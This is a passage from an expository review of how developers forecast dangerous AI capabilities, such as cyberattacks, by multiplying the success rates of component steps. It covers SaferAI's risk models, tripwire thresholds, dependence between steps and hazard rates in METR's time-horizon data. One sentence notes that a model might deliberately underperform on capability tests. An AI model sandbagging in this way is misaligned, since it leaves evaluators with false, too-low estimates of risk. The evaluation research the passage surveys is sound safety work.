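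Language models gained an alternative route of this kind when they learned to use *chain-of-thought*, writing out intermediate reasoning before answering. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that chain-of-thought drastically increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. A forecaster in the days of GPT-3 might reasonably have listed "carry out several operations without writing anything down" among the skills that a long problem requires. Models can still be very bad at that, but many problems no longer require it.

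Pachocki also describes how little developers knew in advance. He compares the abilities of OpenAI's models with their *log-perplexity*, the average loss per token, measured here on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, GPT-4 made productive use of chain-of-thought at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

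This is a strong objection to any claim that developers can list every dangerous ability in advance, but a weaker one to forecasts for a named harm. Specialists can list the steps of a network intrusion from past attacks, and Google DeepMind tries to make similar lists by working back from severe harms to the abilities they require. The lists will tend to be better for attacks that people have already carried out than for methods that only an AI system would find practical.

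Testers can also check a list of component skills against end-to-end results. A chain cannot succeed more often than its weakest step, whether or not the steps depend on one another. If a model completes the whole task 10% of the time but passes the test for a supposedly essential step only 2% of the time, either the model has found another route or the test is harder than the step itself. If whole-task success is well below the product of the steps' success rates, the likely cause is a missing step or a failed handover between steps, though interference between steps could also explain it. The check requires a model that sometimes succeeds, so it cannot reveal a route that no current model uses.

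### Skills that arrive abruptly, and runs that differ

Extending a skill's trend is hardest when no trend is visible. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied this in a very simple setting in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They trained small neural networks to tell whether the digits in three particular positions of a string of 0s and 1s added up to an odd or an even number. Each skill used a different set of three positions, and part of the input indicated which skill to use. Some skills came up much more often in training than others.

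Each skill stayed near zero for a while and then rose steeply, so a tester could have extrapolated little from early scores. Nam and colleagues nevertheless predicted when the skills would appear. In their equations, the time a skill needs is inversely proportional to how often it occurs in training, if all skills start equally weak. With the frequencies they used, the second most common skill should take about 3 times as long as the most common one, and the fifth about 13 times as long. They fitted a single constant to a network trained on one skill, and the equations then predicted when skills would appear in networks trained on five.

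This is a good reply to the claim that abrupt skills are inherently unpredictable. It is harder to apply to a large language model, because nobody knows how often a skill such as finding a software flaw comes up in the training data, or even where one skill ends and the next begins. Each question in the experiment also needed only one skill, so the result does not cover chains of skills.

Chance adds to the uncertainty, because training runs with the same design, data and size can still differ in their random starting values. Nam and colleagues repeated their training at least ten times, and their results show a spread between runs as well as an average. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, a single run that failed to learn a skill noticeably lowered an average.

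Suppose half of all training runs at a certain model size would produce a component skill. The average over many runs would rise smoothly with size, passing through 50% at that point, but a developer who trains one model either gets the skill or does not. If a chain needs five skills and each appears independently in 80% of runs, only about a third of runs produce a model with all five. Repeating the training would reveal these odds. This is practical for small networks but would be extremely expensive for the most capable models, so their developers usually have to forecast from a single run.

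### When the trend itself changes

OpenAI's loss figures depart much further from trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR, plots the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 and fits two straight lines, which meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

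A forecaster using the old trend would have expected it to take 2.7 years to move from 0.76, where the mathematical results began, to 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's next window. At the new rate it takes less than five months. An error that large would outweigh the gains from most possible refinements to the component scores.

Whether the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare computing power. If so, the faster rate reflects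 OpenAI catching up and will not last.

The earlier figures give gw's explanation some support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The slow rate before 2026 therefore reflects a long plateau more than a steady advance, and almost any improvement after a plateau looks dramatic. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

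There is separate evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, which a catch-up at OpenAI cannot explain. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found the abilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. If so, the pace could keep rising, and even a forecast based on the new trend would underestimate progress.

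AI skills do not always speed up together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. Three accelerated, while the fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, continued along a single straight line. Epoch AI says one possible reason is that this test allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. A chain that required both kinds of skill would have sped up only until the slower kind limited it.

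### Tying the forecast to the model instead of the calendar

Forecasters could avoid some of this trouble by predicting the loss at which an ability will appear instead of the date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports part of this idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. If the relation between loss and each component skill held steady, a sevenfold acceleration would make the danger arrive sooner but at the same loss.

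Reinforcement learning breaks the relation between loss and ability, because it can make a model much more capable without changing the underlying model's loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is an internal Anthropic index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
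| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss alone would have shown almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3, and would have suggested that GPT-4.5 was the most capable of the four. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

Component tests are less exposed to this problem, because testers can run them on the finished model, which includes whatever reinforcement learning has added. Testers still have to guess how much the next model will improve. In the earlier example of a twenty-step attack, the success rate at each step rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.95 over three models. If progress were twice as fast, the second model would reach 0.95, and the developer would have no intermediate model to test. From scores of 0.8 on every step, the developer could have inferred that models were getting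 close to completing the attack, but not that they were one model away.

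## The view that the chain is a tool for estimating risk

A developer who knows that AI systems are close to completing an attack can start preparing for it without knowing which system will do it first. People who take the third view see this as the main use of a chain. They multiply the steps to estimate how much harm a model could do, look for the step that limits that harm, and use both results to decide where to set a capability threshold.

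They also have less need to predict when an ability will arrive, because harm does not begin on a single date. Suppose criminals attempt a five-step attack 1,000 times a year. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, about 31 attempts succeed, although someone who tested the attack ten times would probably see no successes. If the success rate for each step rises to 62%, about 92 attempts succeed, and at 73% about 207 do. The date when the ability "arrived" depends on how many successes one chooses to require.

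SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, has taken this approach furthest. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the harm from one kind of attack as

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chain supplies only the third factor. Doubling any of the four doubles the harm, so an AI model that lets criminals launch twice as many attacks is as dangerous, by this measure, as one that doubles their success rate. A capability threshold based on the success rate alone would miss the model that only increases the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues want thresholds for risk itself, as in aviation, where under US regulations failures that would prevent a safe flight must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

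### Building the chain

The modellers first choose a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues used categories that give 560 combinations. They discarded unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favoured attacks that are already common. The remaining nine range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state.

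Next they list the steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. A tactic counted as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. In some scenarios, reconnaissance had a success rate of 100%, because the attack does not begin until the attacker has done it. Good reconnaissance then raised the chances of success at later steps.

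It is hard to decide how finely to divide an attack. Small steps are easier to match to a component test, and they show more precisely where an attacker gets stuck. But an expert who estimates the chance that a state "gains access" to a network can allow for methods that nobody has listed, and splitting the step into named methods removes that allowance. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the separate steps, and then the product of their estimates describes no attack that anyone could carry out.

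For each step, the modellers need a conditional probability, which is the chance that the step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of completing the whole chain, so any error comes from the numbers used. For instance, an expert who is asked for a conditional probability might give the ordinary success rate instead.

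Alternative routes need a different formula. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by phishing, with probability a, or by exploiting a software flaw, with probability b. If the routes are independent, both fail with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, this is 0.58. A modeller who mistook the two routes for required steps would multiply the probabilities and get 0.12. Sometimes an attacker can try only one route. A thief could send data out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but may not get to try both, because a failed attempt could expose the operation. The chance of success is then that of the chosen route, which is at most 0.4 with these numbers.

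The modellers first estimate all these numbers for attackers without AI help, using incident reports, police data and case studies. Information on individual steps is scarce because attackers rarely publicise their failures. Experts then review the figures. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which shows only that one expert could spot planted errors.

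### Turning test scores into probabilities

SaferAI asks experts to convert a model's score on a hacking test into the probability that a criminal who uses the model will succeed. It first tried this in a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The scenario, a criminal group's attack on a large American company, had six parts: the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that a targeted phishing email gets a group in, the chance that the group develops and installs working malware, the chance that it then reaches its goal, and the damage.

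The experts estimated only the fourth part. The researchers told them that a group without AI had a 25% chance of success, a figure that came from professional forecasters. The researchers then showed the experts five of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, in order of difficulty. For each one, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that challenge were the hardest its AI model could solve. The experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

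They discussed the puzzles in two separate groups. The table shows the final estimates of the five experts who answered every question and whose answers the researchers kept.

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle solved | First group (three experts) | Second group (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
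| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them greatly. The second thought that even a perfect score would mean little, because the puzzles are tidy and self-contained while real malware development is messy. The five experts' average for the hardest puzzle is 58%, but none of them gave a figure close to that.

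Murray and colleagues concluded that the models available in early 2025 raised the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The best models now solve about 93% of Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, so the higher range is now the relevant one, and it is also the one on which the experts disagreed most. They disagreed about what success on the puzzles implies about real attacks, so more puzzles of the same kind would not settle the dispute. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that compare how people perform with and without AI.

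The experts had also interpreted the question in different ways. Some wondered whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. In the later method, Murray and colleagues defined it as success in more than 90% of attempts and gave the experts weeks instead of minutes to answer.

For the full study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range.

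The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the probabilities of the steps, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should be less certain of them, but the correlation between that distance and stated uncertainty averaged only 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8.

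A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios and instructed it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the scenario that human experts had also assessed, the model's probabilities for the steps were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total harm could be less than a tenth of theirs.

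### What the cyber risk models estimated

SaferAI built each scenario as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. The network starts with the AI model's test scores and uses experts' estimates of how a given score changes the number of attackers, their attempts, their chances at each step and the damage. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a plausible value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible annual harm. Because each draw uses only one expert's values, a pessimist's estimates stay together, and the final range reflects the experts' differences of opinion.

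In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest increase was for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped people research victims and write convincing emails. AI that could solve every task in the two sets of tests SaferAI used would increase the expected harm further.

The two decreases, for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, are harder to believe. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculate the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

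average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 2, but could be anything from 1 to 20. The average is 4.8. If a simulated expert keeps 2 as the most likely value with AI but narrows the range to 1 to 3, the average falls to 2. The expected harm more than halves, although the most likely value is the same. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way.

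The chain is most useful for finding what limits an attack. For sabotage of a large electricity network, the simulated experts wrote that current AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve all the tests probably could, which made exploit development the step to monitor. Across the nine scenarios, AI improved attackers' chances most at gaining initial access, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this varied widely between scenarios.

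Murray and colleagues use logarithms to work out how much each factor contributes to a change in harm. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the chance of success, harm rises eightfold. Since ln 8 = ln 2 + ln 4, they attribute a third of the increase to the number of attackers and two thirds to the chance of success. No factor dominated across the scenarios, so tracking only the chance of completing the chain would often have missed much of the change. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but think the comparisons can help to set priorities.

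### From completed attacks to dollars

Anterola and colleagues use the same approach to estimate how much harm a specific AI model would do if anyone could use it. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide that total among ten kinds of attack.

One of the ten is ransomware against large companies. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a further 10% because of AI, and $4 million of damage per success. For the success rate of the extra attempts they use 60%, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts. The added harm is

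50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

In this calculation, the ten kinds of attack cause $67.9 billion of harm in total. Nearly three quarters of that comes from simpler, more common crimes such as phishing and invoice fraud. With an AI model that never completed the simulated attack, the total would still be $49.9 billion, so the ability that evaluators watch most closely adds about a quarter of the harm.

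Anterola and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the method. They adjusted the ten parts to add up to $500 billion, so the large share of simple crimes partly reflects their assumptions. They also ignore correlation between the stages of an attack, although their biological risk model accounts for it by considering attackers of different skill levels separately.

Their own figures contain a warning about multiplying steps. Using SaferAI's success rates for the stages of a ransomware attack, they get

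0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

That is about a seventh of the 60% that Mythos Preview achieved in the simulation. The comparison is imperfect because the stages come from a ransomware attack, while the simulation involved taking over a corporate network. But Anterola and colleagues treat both numbers as estimates of the same quantity, and varying the two most doubtful stages only moves the product between 0.05 and 0.12. They do not explain the difference, and they use the measured 60% in their totals. When an end-to-end result exists, it is the better guide to what a model can do, and the chain is mainly useful for showing where the model fails.

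### Acting before the whole ability appears

A threshold that applies only to the completed task can leave little time to respond. Two proposals from 2024 would prompt developers and governments to act in stages. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, by Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix, divides precursor capabilities into zones by how close they are to a dangerous ability. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as their own tests revealed it, and the institutes would protect the information more strictly as models moved into zones closer to the dangerous ability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, by Holden Karnofsky, describes *tripwires*, abilities dangerous enough that a developer who reaches one must have strong safeguards in place, even costly ones.

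A chain can help a developer decide where to set both. Suppose a developer sets a tripwire at a 20% chance of completing a five-step attack. If the steps are equally difficult, a model reaches the tripwire when its chance of success at each step is 0.20^(1/5), or about 0.725. The table shows three successive models.

| Model | Success at each step | Success at the whole attack | Chance that ten whole attempts all fail |
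|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 3% | 73% |
| Second | 0.62 | 9% | 38% |
| Third | 0.73 | 21% | 10% |

Ten end-to-end attempts with the first model would most likely all fail, but component tests would show that it already succeeds at each step half the time. With 100 attempts at each step, testers could estimate the success rate for the whole attack as 3.1%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, if the product model held. Five hundred attempts at the whole attack would give about the same precision but would usually cost much more.

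The developer could then start a warning zone at 0.60 per step. The second model would enter it, leaving the developer one generation to prepare safeguards before the third model crossed the tripwire. If the steps improved twice as fast, the second model would reach 0.74 and skip the zone. A developer who fears such a jump would have to start the zone lower and accept more false alarms.

The rule should apply to the product of the steps' success probabilities, not to each step separately. A model with a 0.9 chance of success on each of four steps and a 0.4 chance on the fifth completes the attack 26% of the time. It has crossed the tripwire, but a rule requiring every step to reach 0.725 would not have triggered.

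Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the whole attack instead. Companies would strengthen their safeguards once a model's completion rate in AISI's simulation, with a fixed amount of computation per attempt, was distinguishable from zero. They define this as a confidence interval whose lower end is above zero, so that the outcome does not depend on one noisy result. But with the type of interval they specify, a single success is always enough to trigger the safeguards. In ten attempts, the first model in the table would have a 27% chance of triggering them, the second 62% and the third 90%. More attempts would make the rule more reliable, and a warning zone based on component tests could cover the period before a model reaches the threshold.

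Company policies in force in April 2026 differed in how much they relied on parts of an attack. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks applied to a model that removed existing obstacles to large-scale hacking by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model could therefore cross it by being strong at one part of the chain. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on additional expected harm "at severe scale", which nobody can assess without some kind of risk model. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards after the model completed AISI's attack in two out of ten attempts. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six.

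OpenAI applied its High classification for biology to GPT-5 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A warning zone would turn such judgements into a rule that outsiders could check. Its value would still depend on whether tests of precursors can predict dangerous capabilities.

### Whether the figures are too precise

The main objection to these estimates is that multiplication makes a series of guesses look like a measurement. In SaferAI's pilot, the experts' estimates for a single step ranged from 38% to 75%, a factor of about two. If they had disagreed that much about each of five steps, always in the same direction, their estimates for the whole attack would have differed by a factor of about 30. Disagreement about the number of attackers and the damage would add to that difference.

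Uncertainty ranges address only part of the problem. Those in SaferAI's models show how unsure the experts are about average values, so they reflect little of the risk from rare disasters that cost far more than usual. Murray and colleagues think the totals are probably too low for that reason. The ranges also leave out routes that nobody listed. And if testers fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, the risk estimates for every scenario will be too low at once.

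The modellers reply that people who avoid numbers still have to make the same guesses, but hide them. If one expert says that AI "significantly" helps hackers and another says that it does not, they may disagree about the facts or only about the word. Murray and colleagues argue that the experts can find exactly where they differ if both give numbers for every step. In the pilot, this exposed the dispute over whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks. Numerical predictions can also be tested. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage does not rise, the modellers have to revise it.

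This reply works best for comparisons. If the experts overestimate the damage per attack by a factor of ten, every total is ten times too high, but the same step still limits the attack. A threshold in dollars or deaths, however, is reliable only when the margin is larger than the likely error. Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion a year, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. Their estimate for unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview is $13.6 billion even with the lowest figure for the cost of cybercrime. Their estimate for access limited to vetted customers is below $1 billion, but this result is much less secure because it depends on guesses about how many criminals the vetting would keep out.

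Data on real attacks could eventually show which estimates are wrong. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that ransomware gangs will each launch substantially more attacks that combine data theft with encryption once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, a set of tests based on real software flaws. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. Proving that AI was responsible would be harder, because AI models keep improving while the companies collect the data.

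## Whether success at one step is independent of success at the others

A forecast that multiplies component scores assumes that the steps are independent. People who dispute this assumption often have different kinds of dependence in mind. Success at one step of an attack may change a model's chances at the next. Some targets may be easier than others at every step. Models that are better at one skill may also be better at the rest, and repeated attempts on the same target may succeed or fail together. Each kind of dependence affects a forecast differently, but people often use evidence about one to argue about another.

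### What component scores can establish alone

Whatever the dependence between steps, the chance P of completing a chain of n steps lies within these limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

The upper limit holds because a model cannot complete the chain more often than it completes the hardest step. The lower limit comes from adding up the failure probabilities. Step 1 fails with probability 1 − p₁, step 2 with probability 1 − p₂, and so on. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of these, so P is at least 1 minus that sum.

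Suppose a model attacks 100 networks in five steps and fails each step on 10 of them. If it fails on the same 10 networks at every step, it succeeds on the other 90. If it fails on a different 10 at each step, it succeeds on only 50. With a success rate of 0.7 per step, it fails each step on 30 networks, and those 150 failures are enough to spoil all 100 attacks.

| Chain | Lowest possible success | Success if independent | Highest possible success |
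|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 0.7 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 5 steps at 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 20 steps at 0.9 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 20 steps at 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

More testing of the separate steps cannot narrow these ranges, because they are calculated as if each step's success rate were known exactly. In the last row, where failures are rare, the product of the success rates is close to the worst case. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence there can overestimate the model's chance of completing the whole chain by only 2 percentage points, but can underestimate it by 17.

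The limits can also help identify inaccurate stage rates. The seven rates that Anterola and colleagues used for a ransomware attack multiply to 8%, while Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in six of ten attempts. Dependence between the stages could explain part of the gap, but it cannot raise the overall success rate above the lowest stage rate, which is 50%. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a true rate of 50%, but the stages' failures would then have to overlap almost completely. More probably, some of the stage rates are too low for that model and network.

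All this assumes that a step's score still applies inside the chain. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, models that could perform two operations in separate calls rarely managed both in one call. Their success rate was far below the lower limit, so combining the operations must have reduced the success rates of the individual operations.

### Easy and hard targets

Steps can be independent on every individual target and still look dependent when testers average over targets. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time on half of the networks and 81% of the time on the other half. The average component score is 0.9, so the product model predicts that a 20-step attack will succeed 12% of the time. The actual rate is

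(0.99²⁰ + 0.81²⁰) / 2 = (0.818 + 0.015) / 2 = 0.42

Nearly all the successes come from the easy networks. To avoid the error, a forecaster has to multiply the steps' success rates for each kind of target, then average the results.

The mixture also makes an attack look less likely to fail as it proceeds, although the risk on any single network stays the same from step to step. Most attempts on hard networks end early, so the surviving attempts are increasingly on easy networks. Of the attempts that reach a given step, 10% fail at step 1, 5.8% at step 6, 3.1% at step 11 and 1.4% at step 20.

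Real tasks that take people equally long appear to differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI models. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, analysed software tasks that METR rates by how long they take a skilled person. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long. Moss calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed at 80% of 21-minute tasks if they were of average difficulty for their length, but that tasks picked at random would have to be 0.8 minutes long for the same success rate.

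METR's figure for that model is 15 minutes, and in the comments its researchers disputed the size of the gap. A statistician who works with METR pointed out that many of the human times are rough estimates. A task with a badly estimated time looks unusually hard or easy for its length, which inflates the differences Moss measured. Using a separate statistical model, the statistician estimated figures for recent systems that were about twice METR's.

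### Skills that improve together, and attempts that fail together

An AI model that writes better exploits than its predecessor is usually better at finding targets too. This is compatible with the product model. In the earlier example of three models with step rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, all the skills rose together, but the steps were independent within each model's own runs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared which tasks different models could complete and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of models. Models tend to fail at the same tasks, but the correlation does not show whether success at one step affects success at the next.

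When skills improve together, the forecast for the whole chain has a wider margin of error. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to score 0.90 on each of 20 steps, and each estimate is typically off by 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the forecast for the whole chain is typically between 0.11 and 0.13. If the skills all improve faster than expected, or all slower, by that same 0.02, the range is 0.08 to 0.19.

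Repeated attempts at the same target may not be independent either. A model that succeeds half the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent tries, but ten tries gain it nothing if it always beats half of the targets and never beats the others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test of retail customer service on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts. It succeeded eight times out of eight on 25% of tasks, compared with the 2% expected if its attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard.

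Retries help an attacker less than they would if attempts were independent. A tester who runs a model ten times on one simulated network learns how well it does on that network, but little about how it would do on others.

### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

A *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. In a chain of equally hard, independent steps, it is constant. If it falls as the task goes on, an agent that gets through the opening steps will probably finish, and a forecast of success based on those steps will be too low.

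Kwa and colleagues collected most of the data in this dispute. They timed skilled people on software tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours, then ran each AI model about eight times on each of 170 tasks and fitted a curve of its success rate against the time people took. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which this curve falls to 50%. It was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and METR estimated it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

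Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is constant for each minute of human time. Success then halves with every additional horizon, like the decay of a radioactive element:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 T₅₀.

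Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were 15 and 59 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to his prediction given the noise in the data.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The constant s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. With this curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32^(1/κ), so a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82 reproduces the four- to sixfold gap. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant rate.

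The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons is itself uncertain. METR (2026) cautioned that the two horizons are not independent, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, so the gap shrank from roughly tenfold to roughly fourfold.

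Hamilton's Weibull curve also fits no better than METR's, as each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves differ mainly at very high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve gives. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, but its enlarged set has 228 tasks in all, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Of these, 31 last eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those.

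### What repeated runs add

The hazard on this curve might fall even if it does not fall within any single run. Hamilton warned that longer tasks in these data also tend to be harder, and Ord had noted in 2025 that averaging over easy and hard tasks would make the hazard appear to fall, as in the example of the two kinds of network.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this is a general problem. Whenever METR's type of curve puts the 80% horizon at most a quarter of the way up to the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards reproduces the curve exactly, and so does some mixture of tasks with rising hazards. More data of the same kind would not help, because all these explanations fit even a perfectly measured curve.

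Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs of the same task. Let Z be a task's difficulty, and suppose a model completes it with probability

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here k describes how the hazard changes within a single task, whereas Hamilton's κ describes the curve for all tasks together. If two runs are independent once the task is fixed, both succeed with probability

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

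A model is as likely to succeed twice on one task as it is to succeed once on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), the model should pass one-hour tasks twice in a row as often as it passes two-hour tasks once.

| Hazard within a task | k | Length at which one success is as likely as two successes on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 4 hours |
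| Constant | 1 | 2 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 hours |

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public sets of runs and found no model with a clearly falling hazard. In the older set, the 95% confidence intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising hazard. For GPT-5, the length in the last column would be 1.2 hours, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.4. For these results, Zhao compared runs that METR launched at different times, because runs launched together might share a technical fault and so agree too often.

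The newer set gives weaker support. Zhao could make the same comparison for five leading models, and three of them showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times and did not separate runs by launch time, none of the ten leading models showed one.

The test also assumes, without a way to check from the data, that difficulty varies equally among short and long tasks and that an hour-long task is equivalent to the first hour of a longer one. If longer tasks contain harder steps, k will exceed 1 even if the agent's own risk never rises during a run. Hamilton's curves are therefore poor evidence that hazards fall, and Zhao's results don't show whether agents deteriorate or long tasks are just harder than their length suggests.

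### When agents do worse than the product predicts

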